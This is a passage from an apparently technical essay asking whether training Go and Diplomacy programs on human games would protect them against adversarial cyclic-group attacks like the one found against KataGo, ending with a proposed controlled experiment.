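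AlphaStar's final results also do not show how much of the benefit came from human data and how much from varied opponents. Tseng and colleagues consider training with a population of strategies a promising way to make Go programs more robust, and this does not require human games.

### Diplomacy agents

Diplomacy is a clearer example of self-play leaving out the way people play. Seven players submit their moves at the same time, and each needs some cooperation from the others to do well. In 2021, researchers at Meta trained an agent entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games.

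A later Meta agent, Diplodocus, stayed close to human play during both training and search. If $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human-imitation network gives to action $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the action's estimated value, this method chooses a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a)-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The second term is a penalty for departing from human play, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. For fixed value estimates, the solution is

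$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose one action 5% of the time and another 95% of the time, and the common action is worth 0.2 more. With $\lambda=0.1$, the agent still chooses the rare action about 0.7% of the time, but with $\lambda=0.01$ it almost never does. A strong enough penalty therefore keeps some inferior human moves in the training games, along with the replies that exploit them.

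In 2022, two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people and came first and third in an Elo ranking. This shows that staying close to human play can prepare an agent for ordinary human opponents, but not how the agent would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

The method would also do little to widen coverage of loops in Go. Even if the penalty were strong enough to make the program copy human play exactly, loops would appear in training only as often as they do in human games. An adversary that makes a long series of moves people rarely choose would still reach positions that almost never appeared in training.

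### FineArt and Golaxy

In early 2023, the researchers who attacked KataGo pointed to a video in which FineArt and Golaxy, two strong Chinese Go programs, appeared to misjudge cyclic test positions. If the programs' developers had used human games in training, this would be evidence that human games do not supply the missing coverage of such positions.

FineArt learned from human games in its early years. Liu Yongsheng, who led the team at Tencent, told Synced (2017) that it trained on databases of human games and by playing against itself. Its overall design followed the 2016 AlphaGo. China Daily (2017) also reported that FineArt studied expert games before starting self-play.

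FineArt also had unusually close contact with strong players. By 9 March 2017, it had played 534 games on Tencent's Go server, many of them against famous professionals, who also helped the team analyse the program's mistakes. Liu thought FineArt was much better than many other programs at capturing races, in which two groups try to capture each other. The fight over a loop is often such a race.

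But the video appeared about six years after these interviews. Tencent could have retrained FineArt without human games in the meantime, so the errors in the video do not show that the 2017 version made them too. If Tencent kept building on the same networks, human pretraining either never taught FineArt to judge loops or had no lasting effect.

It is unclear whether starting from human games widens coverage for Golaxy. *Interview with Golaxy developer Dr. Jinxing*, posted by the forum user 0714952377, is a translation of a May 2019 interview with Golaxy's developer, Jin Xing. Golaxy was then playing 10,000 to 20,000 self-play games a day. Jin thought that learning from human records should give a program a higher starting point, but he considered hardware and model design more important.

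Jin did not say whether Golaxy had used those records. The development team's *Golaxy Brief Introduction* describes the program's network and how it adapts to different board sizes, but does not mention human games. Golaxy's errors are therefore not evidence for or against pretraining.

### KataGo's human-imitation network

In July 2024, the KataGo project released a network trained to predict the moves of human players of all ranks and periods. A user can set it to imitate a particular rank, or professional play in any year back to 1800. There appears to be no published test of this network on cyclic positions.

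Such a test would be easy to run. A researcher could take positions in which one move saves a looped group and compare the probability the network gives that move for players of different ranks. A probability that rises with rank would suggest that the network has learned something about how strong players handle loops. Stronger players find more good moves of every kind, so the researcher would also need positions with an open loop for comparison.

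A good result would need careful interpretation because the network may have trained on games from 2023 or later, when people were using the cyclic attack on purpose. Its developer has also warned against trusting it too much when a player makes a move to which it gave an extremely low probability, which is likely in these games.

### How people handle an unfamiliar loop

Human players also see few large loops, yet many seem to cope with them. The amateurs' wins against Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary are weak evidence of this, because the adversary plays so poorly that an amateur can beat it without defending a loop. Pelrine judged that someone with a few months' experience might have found the moves that would have saved KataGo, which is more direct evidence but is one expert's opinion.

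A person who is unsure whether a group is safe can count the empty points next to it, counting each one only once. This works for a group of any shape, including one the person has never seen. If Wu's explanation is right, KataGo's network learned to count without this precaution.

A game record contains the moves and the result, but usually not the players' reasoning. If a correct and a faulty way of counting lead to the same move in almost every recorded position, a network can imitate people very accurately and still learn the faulty one. More ordinary human games would not correct this. The network needs examples where the two methods disagree, or a design that makes the correct method easier to learn.

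People's advantage therefore probably comes more from reasoning about the position than from wider experience. KataGo's closest equivalent to that reasoning is search, which is slow to correct the program's mistakes about loops.

Researchers could test this explanation by showing closed and open loops to amateurs who have never studied the attack, first for a few seconds and then with time to count. If their quick guesses were often wrong but their answers after counting were right, this would support the idea that deliberate counting makes the difference. No such experiment seems to have been published.

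### A controlled comparison

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same Go program trained with and without human games that also tested it on loops. Ju and colleagues' networks come closest, but they have no counterpart trained by self-play. A proper comparison would use the same architecture, search settings and total computation for three kinds of run:

- **Self-play only:** the network starts from random parameters.
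- **Human start:** the network first trains on human games and spends the remaining computation on self-play.
- **Human games throughout:** the network has the same start, but human games continue to supply 10% of its data.

None of the runs should include deliberately added cyclic positions, and the human games should date from before 2023. Each kind of run needs at least three repetitions, because two runs with identical settings can differ by chance.

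| Measurement | When to take it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Large loops per game and per training row | In the human games and throughout self-play | Whether human games add loops, directly or by changing later play |
| Value estimates for closed and open loops | After pretraining and at regular intervals | Whether the network learns to judge loops and later forgets |
| Win rate of a newly trained adversary | At the end | Whether an opponent can exploit the remaining errors |
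| Games between the finished programs | At the end | Whether any difference is only in general strength |

Each program should face several adversaries at several levels of search, as in tests of a repaired network. Every adversary should have the same training budget.

The experiment would take a lot of compute, and researchers could scale it down only so far. A 9 by 9 board would be too small, because the cyclic adversary needs more room to form a loop. A very small network would not work either, because KataGo's developers warn that six blocks are too few for a network to use information from the whole board. Nine runs the size of KataGo's 2019 run would need up to about 5,100 GPU-days, not counting the compute to train the adversaries.

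Researchers could begin with the pretraining stage, which takes much less compute, and test the networks on closed and open loops before any self-play. The full runs are worthwhile only if the networks judge the loops well, because otherwise self-play has no useful knowledge to preserve. If the errors then returned in the runs that only start from human games, but not in the runs that keep using them, this would show that the network had forgotten what it learned.

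The same networks should also be tested on other rare positions, such as those in the Flying Dagger opening. Human games may contain many more examples of that opening than of large loops, so pretraining on them could cover the opening but not the loops.
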